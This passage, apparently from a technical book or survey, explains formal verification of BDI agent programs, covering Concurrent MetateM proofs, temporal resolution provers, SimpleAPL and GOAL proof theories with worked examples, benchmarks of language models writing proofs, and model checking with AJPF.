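A direct proof shows that this producer serves both consumers. Any finite run that obeys the producer's rules can continue without breaking them, so the producer never needs to backtrack. Suppose it becomes committed to consumer 2 at moment t but does not give to consumer 2 at t. This can only be because it gives to consumer 1 instead, which satisfies every commitment to consumer 1 that existed at t. At t + 1, any commitment to consumer 1 is newer than the one to consumer 2, so the producer gives to consumer 2. The same argument works with the consumers exchanged.

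Every commitment therefore takes at most one extra moment. A request sent at moment m arrives at m + 1 and creates a commitment at m + 2. The producer gives by m + 3 and the consumer receives by m + 4. With n consumers, each commitment would take at most n − 1 extra moments.

The guarantee that each consumer receives within four moments of asking is much stronger than the theorem. It rules out a producer that serves consumer 2 only at moments 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, even though such a producer serves it infinitely often. However, the guarantee holds only if the interpreter tries the oldest commitments first. The theorem needs only the principle of commitment, so it also covers interpreters that use some other fair order.

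### Rules that cannot all be satisfied

As a general axiom, the principle of commitment assumes that agents always succeed. Suppose a programmer mistakenly adds the rule start ⇒ □¬give₂ to the producer. The producer can then never give to consumer 2, but it still becomes committed to doing so. The real interpreter would fail, but the verifier could still prove that both consumers are served, because the axioms would contradict each other and every formula follows from a contradiction.

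A verifier therefore also has to show that the axioms are consistent, just as a Golog verifier has to show that a program has at least one legal execution. The run in the table shows that the original system's axioms are consistent, because it satisfies all the rules and repeats the same two moments forever from moment 4. The producer's rules are even realizable, since a producer that alternates between give₁ and give₂ satisfies them whatever messages arrive.

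The rules also allow the producer to give to a consumer that has not asked for anything. If the alternating producer starts at moment 0, it gives to consumer 2 at moment 1, before consumer 2 has made a request. The actual interpreter would not do this, because it leaves a proposition false unless something makes it true, but that default is not in the rules. To prove that the producer gives only to consumers with an outstanding request, the designer would have to add the default to the axioms or write another rule.

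### When messages are lost or agents fail

The proof assumes that every message arrives after exactly one moment. The theorem still holds even if many messages are lost, because the consumers keep repeating their requests, as long as infinitely many copies arrive of any message that an agent sends infinitely often. Consumer 2 then still hears from consumer 1 infinitely often and asks infinitely often, and infinitely many of its requests reach the producer. Only the waiting time of four moments is no longer guaranteed.

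Whether the agents start together matters for similar reasons. If the producer starts five moments late, it misses some early requests but receives the later ones. If consumer 1 sent only one request, at moment 0, a late producer would never receive it.

Consumer 2 depends on consumer 1 because its only rule makes it ask after receiving ask₁. If consumer 1 crashes, consumer 2 soon stops asking too, and the producer then stops giving to either of them. The theorem covers only the system in which all three agents keep working, so a designer who wanted each consumer to be served independently would need to change consumer 2's rule.

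Fisher and Wooldridge also treat a group of agents that solve problems together. An executive agent broadcasts a problem. One of the other agents can solve it only with the answer to a subproblem, so it broadcasts the subproblem. Another agent solves that and broadcasts the answer, which lets the first solver finish, and the executive eventually learns the solution. The proof follows the messages from agent to agent. Each step depends on a message arriving and an agent keeping its commitment, so the executive gets its solution only if none of these agents fails.

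### Agents that run at different speeds

A synchronous system, in which all agents share the same next moment, is a simplification. In an asynchronous system, each agent has its own sequence of cycles, and consumer 1 may complete ten while the producer completes one. Fisher gives the semantics for this case in the Temporal Logic of the Reals, where moments are real numbers. Since there is always another moment between any two, any number of one agent's cycles can fit between two cycles of another.

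"Next" then has to mean the agent's own next cycle. This does not affect the proof that consumer 1 always asks, which concerns a single agent. Delivery has to become weaker:

[i]p ⇒ ◇[j]p

A message now arrives eventually, with no fixed limit on the delay. The verifier must also assume that every agent keeps running and that no agent completes infinitely many cycles in a finite time. Otherwise, because moments are real numbers, an agent could complete its cycles at moments 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and never reach moment 1.

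With these assumptions, both consumers are still served infinitely often. If consumer 2 made a last request, it would later receive another ask₁ while it was not asking, and its rule would make it ask again, which is a contradiction. As before, the producer therefore receives infinitely many requests from each consumer, and by the principle of commitment it serves each of them infinitely often.

Exclusive use of the resource is easier to violate. The producer's third rule prevents it from sending give₁ and give₂ at the same moment, but doesn't control when they arrive. If give₁ is delayed, both messages can arrive together, and each consumer may then start using the resource. If the resource is a printer, the designer also needs a message for consumers to send when they return it.

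### The interpreters that people built

All of these proofs rely on the software doing what the axioms require. Wooldridge (1994), in *Fisher – Concurrent METATEM*, reported that only prototypes of the language then existed. Fisher, in *Implementing Temporal Logics*, reports that a C++ implementation was relatively slow and had its scheduling built in directly. Adam Kellett later compiled each agent into a linked pair of automata, one for its internal computation and one for its communication with other agents. A system might then be able to copy automata to create new agents, or move them to other machines to balance the load.

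Fisher notes that the first METATEM system stored much or all of the run's history and checked it for loops at each new state, to guarantee that it would find a model of every satisfiable set of propositional rules. The later languages usually omit this check. Without it, an agent may continue forever along a branch on which it can never keep one of its commitments. The producer has no such branches, but a verifier cannot assume that the original theorem applies to other agents.

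### Getting rid of the belief operator

A computer can find the proof about the two consumers without any help. The first step is to remove the operator [i]. Fisher describes a semantics in which each proposition carries the name of its agent, so [rp]ask₁ becomes a simple proposition such as rp.ask₁. Let Sem(c) be the temporal formula that describes agent c. For two synchronous agents running in parallel,

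Sem(c₁ ∥ c₂) = Sem(c₁) ∧ Sem(c₂) ∧ comms(c₁, c₂)

where comms describes the communication between them. For the two consumers and the producer, it would include

□(rc₂.ask₂ ⇒ ○rp.ask₂)

The whole system now needs only nine propositions: four for the producer, two for consumer 1 and three for consumer 2. Propositional temporal logic is decidable, so a program can determine whether the theorem follows.

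This translation builds in the principle of commitment. The producer's second rule becomes □(●rp.ask₂ ⇒ ◇rp.give₂), which is false on any run where consumer 2 asks and never receives. The unfair producer therefore no longer satisfies the rules. This makes the proof easier but leaves implicit the assumption that the interpreter keeps its commitments.

### Temporal resolution

Temporal resolution extends resolution, the method of proof by contradiction that Green used in QA3, to temporal rules. For initial and step rules, it works much like ordinary resolution. For example, a step rule with ask on its right side and another with ¬ask on its right side combine into a new rule that contains neither.

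Eventualities need a rule of their own. In a simplified form, it allows the prover to derive

Q ⇒ ((¬A) W l)

from A ⇒ ○□¬l and Q ⇒ ◇l. If A is ever true, then l is false at every later moment. So if l has to come true eventually, A cannot be true before it does.

As an example, take the proof that consumer 1 always asks. Since only one agent is involved, its name can be left out. The prover assumes that consumer 1 stops asking at some point, using a new proposition f:

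1. start ⇒ ask₁
2. ask₁ ⇒ ○ask₁
3. start ⇒ f
4. f ⇒ ◇¬ask₁

According to rule 2, once ask₁ is true it stays true. The prover can therefore apply the eventuality rule with ask₁ as A, ¬ask₁ as l and f as Q. The result is f ⇒ (¬ask₁ W ¬ask₁), which simplifies to f ⇒ ¬ask₁. This contradicts the initial state, where f and ask₁ are both true.

The prover searches for a loop, a set of step rules that keep l false forever, so the user doesn't have to invoke induction here. In this example rule 2 forms a loop by itself, but in general the prover has to combine several step rules, and finding the right combination is most of the difficulty of temporal resolution.

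The original method formed every combination of step rules and searched the resulting graph for loops. The search is fast, but 20 step rules have more than a million combinations. In the 1990s Clare Dixon developed a breadth-first search designed to form only the combinations it needed, and built the prover Clatter around it. Clatter was slowed by its connection to a separate program for ordinary resolution. Ullrich Hustadt's TRP translated as much of the work as possible, including the loop search, into ordinary resolution. Boris Konev rewrote TRP in C++ as TRP++. According to Fisher, TRP was very competitive with other decision procedures in tests, and TRP++ performed very well against other provers for propositional temporal logic.

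### Provers for first-order rules

The nine propositions describe a system with exactly two consumers. To cover any number of consumers with one rule, the designer needs first-order logic:

∀x □(ask(x) → ◇give(x))

Fisher and Wooldridge's 1997 journal version of their work is based on first-order temporal logic with belief operators, which is much more expressive but neither complete nor decidable.

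Around 2000, Ian Hodkinson, Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev found a useful compromise, the monodic formulas, in which each part that begins with a temporal operator has at most one free variable. The formula for the consumers is monodic because the only free variable in ◇give(x) is x. METATEM's railway rule is not, because ◇permit(T, S) has two free variables, one for the train and one for the station. If there is only one station, the rule can use ◇permit(T) and becomes monodic. The monodic fragment has complete proof systems, and some parts of it are decidable.

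In *TeMP*, Hustadt, Konev and colleagues presented the first experimental system for testing whether monodic formulas are valid. The system uses an efficient resolution prover for ordinary first-order logic for its core operations. Ludwig and Hustadt point out that TeMP's architecture cannot guarantee fair derivations. A first-order loop search may run forever, so a prover that finishes one search before starting another can miss a contradiction. Their prover TSPASS advances all the searches together, the same remedy as rotating through the vacuum robot's searches for Do(a).

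In tests, TSPASS was competitive with TeMP. One test case, a robot specification that contradicted itself, took less than a second. According to the prover's documentation, *TSPASS*, the program can also construct models of satisfiable propositional formulas automatically. If a conjecture is false, its negation and the rules have a model together, and that model is a run that violates the specification. A designer who tried to prove that the producer never gives to consumer 2 too early could get a run in which the producer gives before the first request.

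TSPASS assumes that new objects can appear over time but existing ones never disappear. If consumers can leave the system, the designer would have to represent this with another predicate, such as active(x).

These provers are hard to compare with newer tools. *Exploring formal verification for first order linear temporal logic modulo theories*, a research proposal, describes choosing a suitable tool as challenging and plans to translate the existing tools' test problems into a common format.

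### Provers for time and belief

Other provers keep the belief operator. In *A tableau-based proof method for temporal logics of knowledge and belief*, Wooldridge, Dixon and Fisher (1998) gave decision procedures for two logics that combine linear time with what several agents know or believe. A tableau procedure tries to build a model of the negated conjecture. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the conjecture is valid. In *An analytic tableau calculus for a temporalised belief logic*, Ma, Orgun and Adi later proved a similar method sound and complete for a logic that adds linear time to an existing logic of belief.

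*Clausal resolution in a logic of rational agency* (Dixon, Fisher and Bolotov, 2002) extended resolution to the branching-time logic CTL combined with KD45, a standard logic of belief. KD45 assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent, that the agent has correct beliefs about what it does and does not believe, and that it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. The last assumption is harmless for the two consumers, whose rules need almost no inference. But for Konolige's agent, which has a single inference rule, a prover based on KD45 would prove that the agent believes things it can never derive.

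Reasoning about time and knowledge together is also computationally demanding. In *Taming the Complexity of Temporal Epistemic Reasoning*, Dixon, Fisher and Konev call its complexity potentially prohibitive and propose a logic with lower complexity for problems in which exactly one proposition from a given set is true at a time. For example, suppose 20 consumers share one resource and exactly one of them holds it at any moment. If each consumer has a proposition saying that it holds the resource, and these propositions are unrestricted, a prover may have to consider over a million combinations of truth values, but only 20 of them have a single holder.

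## SimpleAPL and GOAL: proofs about programs with beliefs and goals

KD45 is unsuitable for Konolige's agent because it assumes that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which logicians call logical omniscience. A verifier who relies on this assumption may approve a program that never draws the conclusion it needs.

### Belief operators that refer to program states

In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000), Wooldridge asked for logics in which every formula about an agent's beliefs can be interpreted in terms of the states of a real program. He called such logics computationally grounded.

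A grounded logic can still make agents omniscient. On one common definition, an agent knows p if p is true in every state of the system in which the agent's memory is the same as it is now. This definition is grounded because it refers only to program states. But arithmetic is the same in every state, so under this definition an agent that stores the number 8,633 knows that it equals 89 × 97, even if the agent cannot multiply.

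*Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, by Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, therefore bases the logic on how the program reasons. The logic may treat an agent's beliefs as closed under logical consequence if the agent contains a complete classical reasoner, but should not if the agent only looks up facts in a list. The programs are BDI agents, written in terms of beliefs, desires (or goals) and intentions (or plans). Agents written in the language SimpleAPL look up facts in a list, while those written in GOAL believe every consequence of what they store.

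### A cleaner with two rooms and a battery

SimpleAPL is a cut-down version of the agent languages 3APL and 2APL, without variables, communication or rules for revising plans. *A Logic of Agent Programs* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2007) gave the first logic for it. A SimpleAPL agent's state consists of the facts it believes, its goals and its plans in progress. The agent treats any fact missing from its beliefs as false, and drops a goal as soon as it believes the goal is achieved.

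The example is another vacuum cleaner, this time with two rooms and a battery that lasts for one use.

| Action | Beliefs it requires | Change in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| moveR | room1 | room2 replaces room1 |
| moveL | room2 | room1 replaces room2 |
| suck | room1, battery | add clean1, remove battery |
| suck | room2, battery | add clean2, remove battery |
| charge | no battery | add battery |

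The agent starts in room 1 with a charged battery and the goals clean1 and clean2. It has three rules for adopting plans:

1. If it wants clean1 and the battery is charged: suck if in room 1, otherwise moveL and then suck.
2. If it wants clean2 and the battery is charged: suck if in room 2, otherwise moveR and then suck.
3. If the battery is empty: charge if in room 2, otherwise moveR and then charge.

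When several rules apply, the program does not specify which one to apply. An execution strategy determines when the agent may adopt a new plan. Under the non-interleaved strategy, the agent finishes one plan before it adopts another. Under the interleaved strategy, it can adopt a plan at any time and execute the next step of any plan in progress.

### The program as a formula

Alechina and colleagues translate the program into propositional dynamic logic (PDL), a decidable logic whose formulas contain programs. The expression ρ₁; ρ₂ means ρ₁ followed by ρ₂, ρ₁ ∪ ρ₂ means a choice between them, φ? is a test, and ρ\* repeats ρ zero or more times. There are two ways to talk about the result of a program:

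- ⟨ρ⟩φ: some complete execution of ρ ends in a state where φ is true.
- [ρ]φ: every complete execution of ρ ends in a state where φ is true.

The translation adds a belief operator B and a goal operator G. Bp is true exactly when p is in the agent's list of beliefs, and Gp is true exactly when p is in its list of goals. Neither operator applies to compound formulas, so the logic cannot express that the agent believes p → q, and the problem of logical omniscience does not arise.

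An "if" becomes a choice between two tested branches. With c₁ for clean1, r₁ for room1, b for battery, s for suck and l for moveL, rule 1 becomes

(Gc₁ ∧ Bb)?; ((Br₁?; s) ∪ (¬Br₁?; l; s))

The program *vac* is the choice between this expression and the corresponding ones for the other two rules. In one pass through *vac*, the agent adopts one rule and completes its plan.

The prover also needs axioms about the actions. For moveR, written r, one of them is

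Bc₁ ∧ Br₁ ∧ ¬Bb ∧ Gc₂ → [r](Br₂ ∧ Bc₁ ∧ ¬Bb ∧ Gc₂)

Moving right changes which room the agent is in, but not its battery, its belief that room 1 is clean or its goal of cleaning room 2. Other axioms specify when an action is possible or impossible.

Alechina and colleagues proved that their axioms are sound and complete. They also proved that the translation is faithful, meaning that the agent can reach a given state with no plan in progress if and only if repeated passes through *vac* can reach the matching state in the logic. This second proof covers the step from program text to formulas, which Wooldridge and Ciancarini's method also requires.

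### What the provers established

For the non-interleaved strategy, Alechina and colleagues state two results about three passes through the program:

- Gc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Bb ∧ Br₁ → ⟨vac³⟩(Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂)
- Gc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Bb ∧ Br₁ → [vac³](Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂)

The first formula means that the agent can have both rooms clean after three plans, and the second means that it will have both clean if it completes three plans. One can check this by hand, since the agent either cleans room 1, moves to room 2 to recharge and then cleans room 2, or goes to room 2 first, cleans it, recharges and returns to room 1. The theorem prover MSPASS verified the first formula almost instantly through its web interface.

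They also proved that the agent never gives up a goal before it believes the goal is achieved: Gc₁ → [vac⁺](Bc₁ ∨ Gc₁), where vac⁺ means one or more passes. They used MSPASS only for formulas without repetition, so MSPASS proved that a single pass preserves Bc₁ ∨ Gc₁, and a second prover, PDL-TABLEAU, extended the result to any number of passes. An agent that never cleans anything also has this property, since it keeps its goal forever.

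Alechina and colleagues call formulas with ⟨ ⟩ liveness properties and formulas with [ ] safety properties. These terms have different meanings in temporal logic, and the difference affects what the proofs guarantee. Suppose a programmer forgets the battery condition in rule 2. After cleaning room 1, the agent may adopt rule 2 with an empty battery, move to room 2, and be unable to suck. It cannot adopt another plan until it finishes this one, so it never recharges. Yet both formulas about vac³ remain true, the first because the agent could have recharged in time, and the second because it covers only complete executions and this agent never completes its second plan. To rule this out, the verifier has to prove separately that the agent can complete every plan it adopts, which is true of the original program.

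Formulas with [vac⁺] also do not cover the states in the middle of a plan. For example, one requirement might be that the agent is never in room 2 with an empty battery while room 2 is still dirty. This holds at the end of every plan, but after cleaning room 1 the agent moves to room 2 to recharge, and it violates the requirement between moveR and charge. To prove □φ in the sense of temporal logic, a verifier must also check these intermediate states.

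The speed of MSPASS depended on some manual work, because Alechina and colleagues chose the axioms for each proof and entered them by hand. One of these axioms appears to be wrong as printed. It gives an agent that sucks in room 2, and already believes that room 1 is clean, the goal of cleaning room 1 afterwards. The result about keeping goals still holds when the axiom is corrected, but PDL-TABLEAU could not have detected the mistake.

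Software could instead generate the axioms by listing every combination of beliefs and goals for each action. This gives 64 combinations for the two rooms, or 36 excluding those where the agent wants something it already believes to be true. With ten rooms, the full list would have about 21 million entries per action. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that this approach more or less reduces theorem proving to model checking, and suggest borrowing more compact axioms from the situation calculus.

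### The same program with interleaved plans

Under the interleaved strategy, the cleaner can fail without any change to its program:

| Step | Agent's action | Room | Battery | Remaining plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adopts rules 1 and 2 and checks which room it is in | 1 | charged | suck (rule 1); moveR, suck (rule 2) |
| 2 | suck, for rule 1 | 1 | empty | moveR, suck (rule 2) |
| 3 | adopts rule 3 and checks the room | 1 | empty | moveR, suck (rule 2); moveR, charge (rule 3) |
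| 4 | moveR, for rule 2 | 2 | empty | suck (rule 2); moveR, charge (rule 3) |

The agent is now next to its charger but cannot use it. The plan for rule 3 starts with moveR, which is possible only in room 1, and the plan for rule 2 needs a charged battery. The agent cannot adopt rules 2 and 3 again while their plans are in progress, and it no longer has the goal for rule 1, so room 2 stays dirty forever.

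Alechina and colleagues report no proofs for the interleaved strategy, so MSPASS did not find this run. The strategy's translation uses an extra operator for interleaving programs, which PDL provers do not accept. Rewriting the formula without the operator may make it doubly exponentially longer.

*Reasoning about agent execution strategies* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2008) describes strategies more neatly, by giving each rule a flag that is true while its plan is in progress. The agent may adopt a rule under the interleaved strategy if that rule's own flag is false, and under the non-interleaved strategy if all flags are false. The paper gives a sound and complete set of axioms for each strategy.

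In *Reasoning about agent deliberation* (2010), Alechina, Dastani and colleagues extended this to four strategies. The verifier changes the strategy by replacing the axioms that describe it, while the translation of the program stays fixed. They also changed the language so that an agent abandons a plan when its next action is impossible. With this change, the cleaner no longer gets stuck at step 4. It drops the plan for rule 3, adopts the rule again, and charges at once because it is already in room 2.

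The 2010 paper's example is an agent that is at home while it is raining and wants to have breakfast and be at work. Its plan for getting to work is to take an umbrella if it is raining and sunglasses otherwise, then walk. It can eat breakfast only at home. Under the non-interleaved strategy, the agent may carry out the plan for work first and never get breakfast.

Another strategy in the same paper adopts one rule in each cycle and then executes one step of every plan in progress. If looking at the weather counts as a step, the agent always gets both. Even if it adopts the plan for work first, it spends the first cycle looking at the weather, takes the umbrella and eats in the second, and walks to work in the third. If looking at the weather does not count as a step, the agent already has its umbrella after the first cycle and may leave in the second before it eats. Proofs about BDI agents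 can therefore depend on small details of the interpreter.

Agents that can change their plans require a further extension of the logic. *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs* (Alechina, 2012) describes a version with an explicit operator for having a plan.

All of the SimpleAPL proofs assume that the agent's beliefs are correct and its actions always succeed. If the suction fails in room 1, the agent still adds clean1 to its beliefs and drops the goal, so Bc₁ is true even though the room is dirty. Alechina and colleagues say that adding the state of the environment to the models can relax these assumptions. The preconditions and effects of actions would then refer to the environment, and the agent could be mistaken about both. The verifier would also have to supply a model of the room and the suction, and the proof would not show whether that model matches the real ones.

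### GOAL: from single actions to whole runs

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduces the language GOAL. Earlier agent languages mostly represented a goal as a plan. In GOAL, a goal is a formula that describes a state the agent wants to reach. Instead of stored plans, the agent has a set of conditional actions of the form "if this condition on my beliefs and goals holds, I may do action *a*".

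The formula Bφ is true if φ follows from the agent's stored beliefs in classical propositional logic. GOAL agents are therefore omniscient by definition, and the logic is grounded only if the interpreter finds every consequence. This is possible in principle because propositional logic is decidable, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. De Boer and colleagues accept that an implementation may have to restrict the agent's reasoning.

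Goals follow weaker laws than beliefs. An agent can want to be at home and want to be at the cinema without wanting to be in both places at once, so Gφ and Gψ do not imply G(φ ∧ ψ). By default, the agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal.

The proof theory starts with Hoare triples, which Tony Hoare introduced for ordinary programs in 1969. The triple

{φ} b {ψ}

means that if φ is true and the agent attempts action b, then ψ is true afterwards. If b is impossible at that moment, nothing changes, so ψ must already be true. The user supplies triples for the effects of each action on the agent's beliefs, including triples for what stays the same. General rules then give the effects on its goals. For example, {Gφ} a {Bφ ∨ Gφ} holds for every action a except the special action of dropping a goal.

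To get from single actions to whole runs, de Boer and colleagues use three relations, adapted from UNITY, a language for parallel programs:

- *φ unless ψ*: once φ is true, it stays true until ψ is true, if that ever happens. This holds exactly if every action b of the agent satisfies {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}.
- *φ ensures ψ*: in addition, ψ eventually becomes true. It is enough to prove the triples for "unless" and find one action b that satisfies {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ}.
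- *φ leads to ψ*: a chain of "ensures" steps goes from φ to ψ, possibly with several branches.

The rule for "ensures" relies on fairness, which requires every run of a GOAL agent to attempt each action infinitely often. If φ is true and ψ is not, φ stays true at least until the helpful action b is attempted, and b then makes ψ true. Fairness plays the same role as the principle of commitment in the proofs about Concurrent MetateM. The verifier needs to check only a finite list of triples, one or more for each action in the program text, rather than an infinite run.

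### The shopping agent

The example in the GOAL paper is an agent that buys two books online, *The Intentional Stance* (T) and *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* (I). For each book that it still wants to buy, it has four conditional actions:

| Condition | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| on the user's home page or the cart page | go to the shop | on the shop's main page |
| on the shop's main page, book not in cart | search for the book | on the book's page |
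| on the book's page | put the book in the cart | book in cart, on the cart page |
| book in cart | pay (possible only on the cart page) | everything in the cart bought, on the shop's main page |

The specification is that if an agent starts on the home page with an empty cart and wants both books, it eventually believes that it has bought both.

De Boer and colleagues first prove that every action preserves two properties. The first is that the agent is never on two web pages at once. The second, *status(book)*, is that once a wanted book is in the cart, it stays there until the agent has bought it, and then it remains bought. Proving that paying preserves *status(book)* takes a separate argument. On the cart page, paying turns a book in the cart into a bought book. On any other page, paying is impossible, so nothing changes.

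The main proof is a chain of seven "ensures" steps:

1. From the home page, the agent reaches the shop.
2. From the shop, it reaches the page of T or the page of I. Suppose it is T.
3. It puts T in the cart.
4. It returns to the shop, with T either in the cart or bought.
5. It reaches the page of I.
6. It puts I in the cart.
7. It pays, and has bought both books.

If the agent finds I first, steps 3 to 7 are the same with the books exchanged.

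De Boer and colleagues work out the first step and leave the rest to the reader. On the home page, the agent cannot search, because searching requires it to be on the shop's main page, and it cannot be on two pages at once. For similar reasons, it cannot put anything in the cart or pay. Attempting these actions changes nothing, so the starting condition remains true. The agent can go to the shop, which makes the next condition in the chain true without changing the cart or the agent's goals.

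### A run on which the agent never buys the books

Step 7 fails for the program as printed. On the cart page the agent can pay, but its first conditional action also allows it to go back to the shop:

| Moment | Page | In the cart | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | home page | – | go to the shop |
| 1 | shop | – | search for T |
| 2 | page of T | – | put T in the cart |
| 3 | cart | T | go to the shop |
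| 4 | shop | T | search for I |
| 5 | page of I | T | put I in the cart |
| 6 | cart | T, I | go to the shop |
| 7 | shop | T, I | none possible |

At moment 7 the agent cannot search, because both books are already in the cart. It cannot pay either, because it is not on the cart page and has no action that would take it back there. It therefore stays in the shop forever with two unpaid books. Fairness does not help, because the agent can attempt every action infinitely often without changing anything.

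The Hoare triples show that the proof fails at step 7, which requires every action to preserve the starting condition or achieve the goal. Going to the shop does not achieve the goal, and it breaks the starting condition, which includes being on the cart page. Step 4 also has a minor slip, since its starting condition omits that the agent is on the cart page, although step 3 provides this.

The program is easy to repair by restricting the first conditional action to the home page, so that the agent has to pay whenever it reaches the cart page. It then buys the books one at a time, and all seven steps hold once step 4 includes the cart page. The proof theory is unaffected, since checking every triple with its rules would have exposed the error.

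With two books, the agent has eight conditional actions. The proof has twelve steps, counting steps 3 to 7 twice for the two possible orders. Each step requires a triple for each action, so the proof needs 96 triples, nearly all of them trivial. People are not good at checking such lists. There are only five web pages, and each book is either not in the cart, in the cart or bought, so there are at most 45 states, and a computer could even try them all. Model checkers for GOAL programs search in this way.

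### Checking the proofs by machine

A proof assistant would have rejected step 7. In papers from 2021 and 2022, Alexander Birch Jensen of the Technical University of Denmark described embedding GOAL's verification framework in Isabelle/HOL, an interactive proof assistant comparable to PVS. He argued that people should not have to trust a verification tool merely because it has performed well in tests. The framework he started from covers a single agent with propositional beliefs and has no messages or percepts, so only the agent's own actions change its beliefs.

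Formalization also tests the definitions. Suppose a GOAL agent wants the lights and the heating on, and believes that the lights are already on. By the definition of a mental state, "the lights are on" is not a separate goal as long as the agent believes it. If an action then removes this belief, the definition requires "the lights are on" to become a goal again, and de Boer and colleagues say that it does. But their formula for updating goals after such an action only removes goals, so the result is not a legal mental state by their definition. Anyone who formalized these definitions in Isabelle would fail to prove that an update always produces a legal mental state, and would have to change one of the definitions.

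MSPASS found its proofs without guidance, but it assumed the axioms about SimpleAPL without checking them. In Isabelle, the user can define the semantics of the language once and derive the rules for Hoare triples from it, so a mistaken rule cannot be proved. However, the user has to direct the difficult parts of each proof, as with the termination theorem for CASL in PVS. Isabelle can also call automatic provers for individual steps. For the shopping agent, these provers could probably prove most of the 96 triples, leaving the user to choose the seven intermediate conditions.

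For larger programs, interactive proofs can take years. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in Isabelle/HOL in 2009. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The project took around 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into the seL4 proof and the rest into reusable tools and methods. An agent program is usually much shorter than a kernel, but a complete verification would also have to cover its interpreter.

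### Language models as proof writers

Language models could reduce this effort, because a proof assistant checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. In May 2025, Zhe Ye and colleagues published Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in the language of the proof assistant Lean. In a single attempt at each task, the best model they tested wrote correct code for 61.4 percent of the tasks but a correct proof for only 3.6 percent.

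In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues reported much higher rates on a larger collection of 12,504 formal specifications. The models had to write both a program and the material a checker needs to verify it. They succeeded on 27 percent of the tasks in Lean, 44 percent in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and 82 percent in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds much of the proof automatically. On a related test that supplies the Dafny program and asks only for the verification, they reported that language models' success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. Models have improved a good deal since then and may now exceed these rates.

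Most tasks in the two collections are short functions that take an input, return an output and stop. Neither collection consists of agent programs. A proof about the shopping agent involves an execution strategy, fairness and a run that may never end. Still, each of its Hoare triples is a small statement about one action, similar to what these models already prove. The intermediate conditions would be harder, because they require an idea of how the agent makes progress.

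Even if proofs take less work, the specification still has to be written correctly. Ye and colleagues also asked the models to write formal specifications from English descriptions, and the best model got 51.0 percent of them right. The proof checker cannot catch errors in a specification.

The shopping agent's specification is incomplete because it requires the agent to buy two books but does not forbid it to buy others. Paying buys everything in the cart, so a repaired agent that added a third book to every order would still satisfy the specification.

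## AJPF: checking an autonomous system's decisions by exhaustive search

Model checking, the main alternative to proof, would find the run in which the shopping agent never pays, and nobody would have to choose intermediate conditions or check 96 Hoare triples. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, call it the most successful and influential way to verify agent programs and attribute this to its automation.

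### Models instead of formulas

In *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto*, Halpern and Vardi (1991) argued for representing an agent's knowledge as a model, made up of the situations the agent considers possible, and checking whether a formula is true in that model. Since McCarthy's advice taker, researchers had usually represented an agent's knowledge as a collection of formulas and used theorem proving to find out what follows from them.

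The puzzle of the muddy children illustrates the difference. Ann and Ben both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy and asks each child whether they know if they are muddy. Both answer no at the same moment. He asks again, and both answer yes.

A model of the puzzle starts with four situations: both are muddy, only Ann is, only Ben is, or neither is. The father's announcement removes the last one. If only Ann were muddy, she would see a clean forehead and answer yes, so her "no" removes that situation. Ben's "no" likewise removes the one in which only he is muddy, leaving the one in which both are. A theorem prover would also need axioms about what the children do *not* know. Ann's seeing mud on Ben does not imply that she doesn't know whether her own forehead is muddy, so somebody has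 to add that as a separate axiom.

Checking is also fast once the model exists. Evaluating a propositional formula in one given situation takes time proportional to the formula's length, whereas proving it valid can take exponential time with known methods. But the model can be enormous, starting with over a million situations for 20 children.

Halpern and Vardi wrote about an agent's knowledge, but a verifier faces the same choice between describing a program with axioms and building a model of its runs. Hardware engineers had already used models successfully. Early model checkers could handle several thousand states. Around 1990, researchers began to represent whole sets of states with binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure. This let them check examples with 10²⁰ states, and soon more than 10¹⁰⁰. In an editorial note to the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis,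 Vardi later wrote that model checking often gives engineers in the electronics industry considerable assurance that their initial designs are correct.

According to Yang and Holvoet, the first significant attempt to model-check BDI programs translated a version of the agent language AgentSpeak into the input language of SPIN, a widely used model checker. They object that this verified an abstract version of the system instead of the real implementation, and that the translation was hard to understand.

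### How AJPF explores an agent program

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids the translation by running the agent program itself. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe the design and apply it to several examples. It works as follows:

1. The agent program runs in an interpreter written in Java. A toolkit called AIL gives the interpreters for different BDI languages the same data structures for beliefs, goals and intentions, so the checker can inspect them.
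2. The interpreter runs on Java PathFinder, a Java virtual machine that can save its complete state and return to it later.
3. At each step, a scheduler chooses among the agents that are awake. If there are several possibilities, or if the program asks for a random number, the checker follows one possibility to its end, goes back, and tries the next.
4. If the checker reaches a state that it has already explored, it does not explore it again. It can therefore deal with agents that never stop, as long as they have finitely many states.
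5. During the search, an automaton keeps track of what the specification still requires. If some run violates the specification, the checker reports it.

*Model Checking AORTA* (2015) applies AJPF to agents that reason about organizations. It reports that the checker builds the combination of program and automaton step by step. The checker can therefore find an error before generating every state.

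Specifications use the operators of linear temporal logic together with five others:

| Formula | True if |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs, using the inference built into its language |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is one of its goals, and it has selected a plan for f |
| A f | the last action that changed the environment was this agent's action f |
| P f | f is true in the simulated environment |

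These operators refer directly to the program's state, so the logic is grounded in Wooldridge's sense. f must be a simple fact such as *broken(x)*, with no variables. Each operator applies to one agent at a time and needs a label in a system with several agents.

### A satellite that has to keep its place

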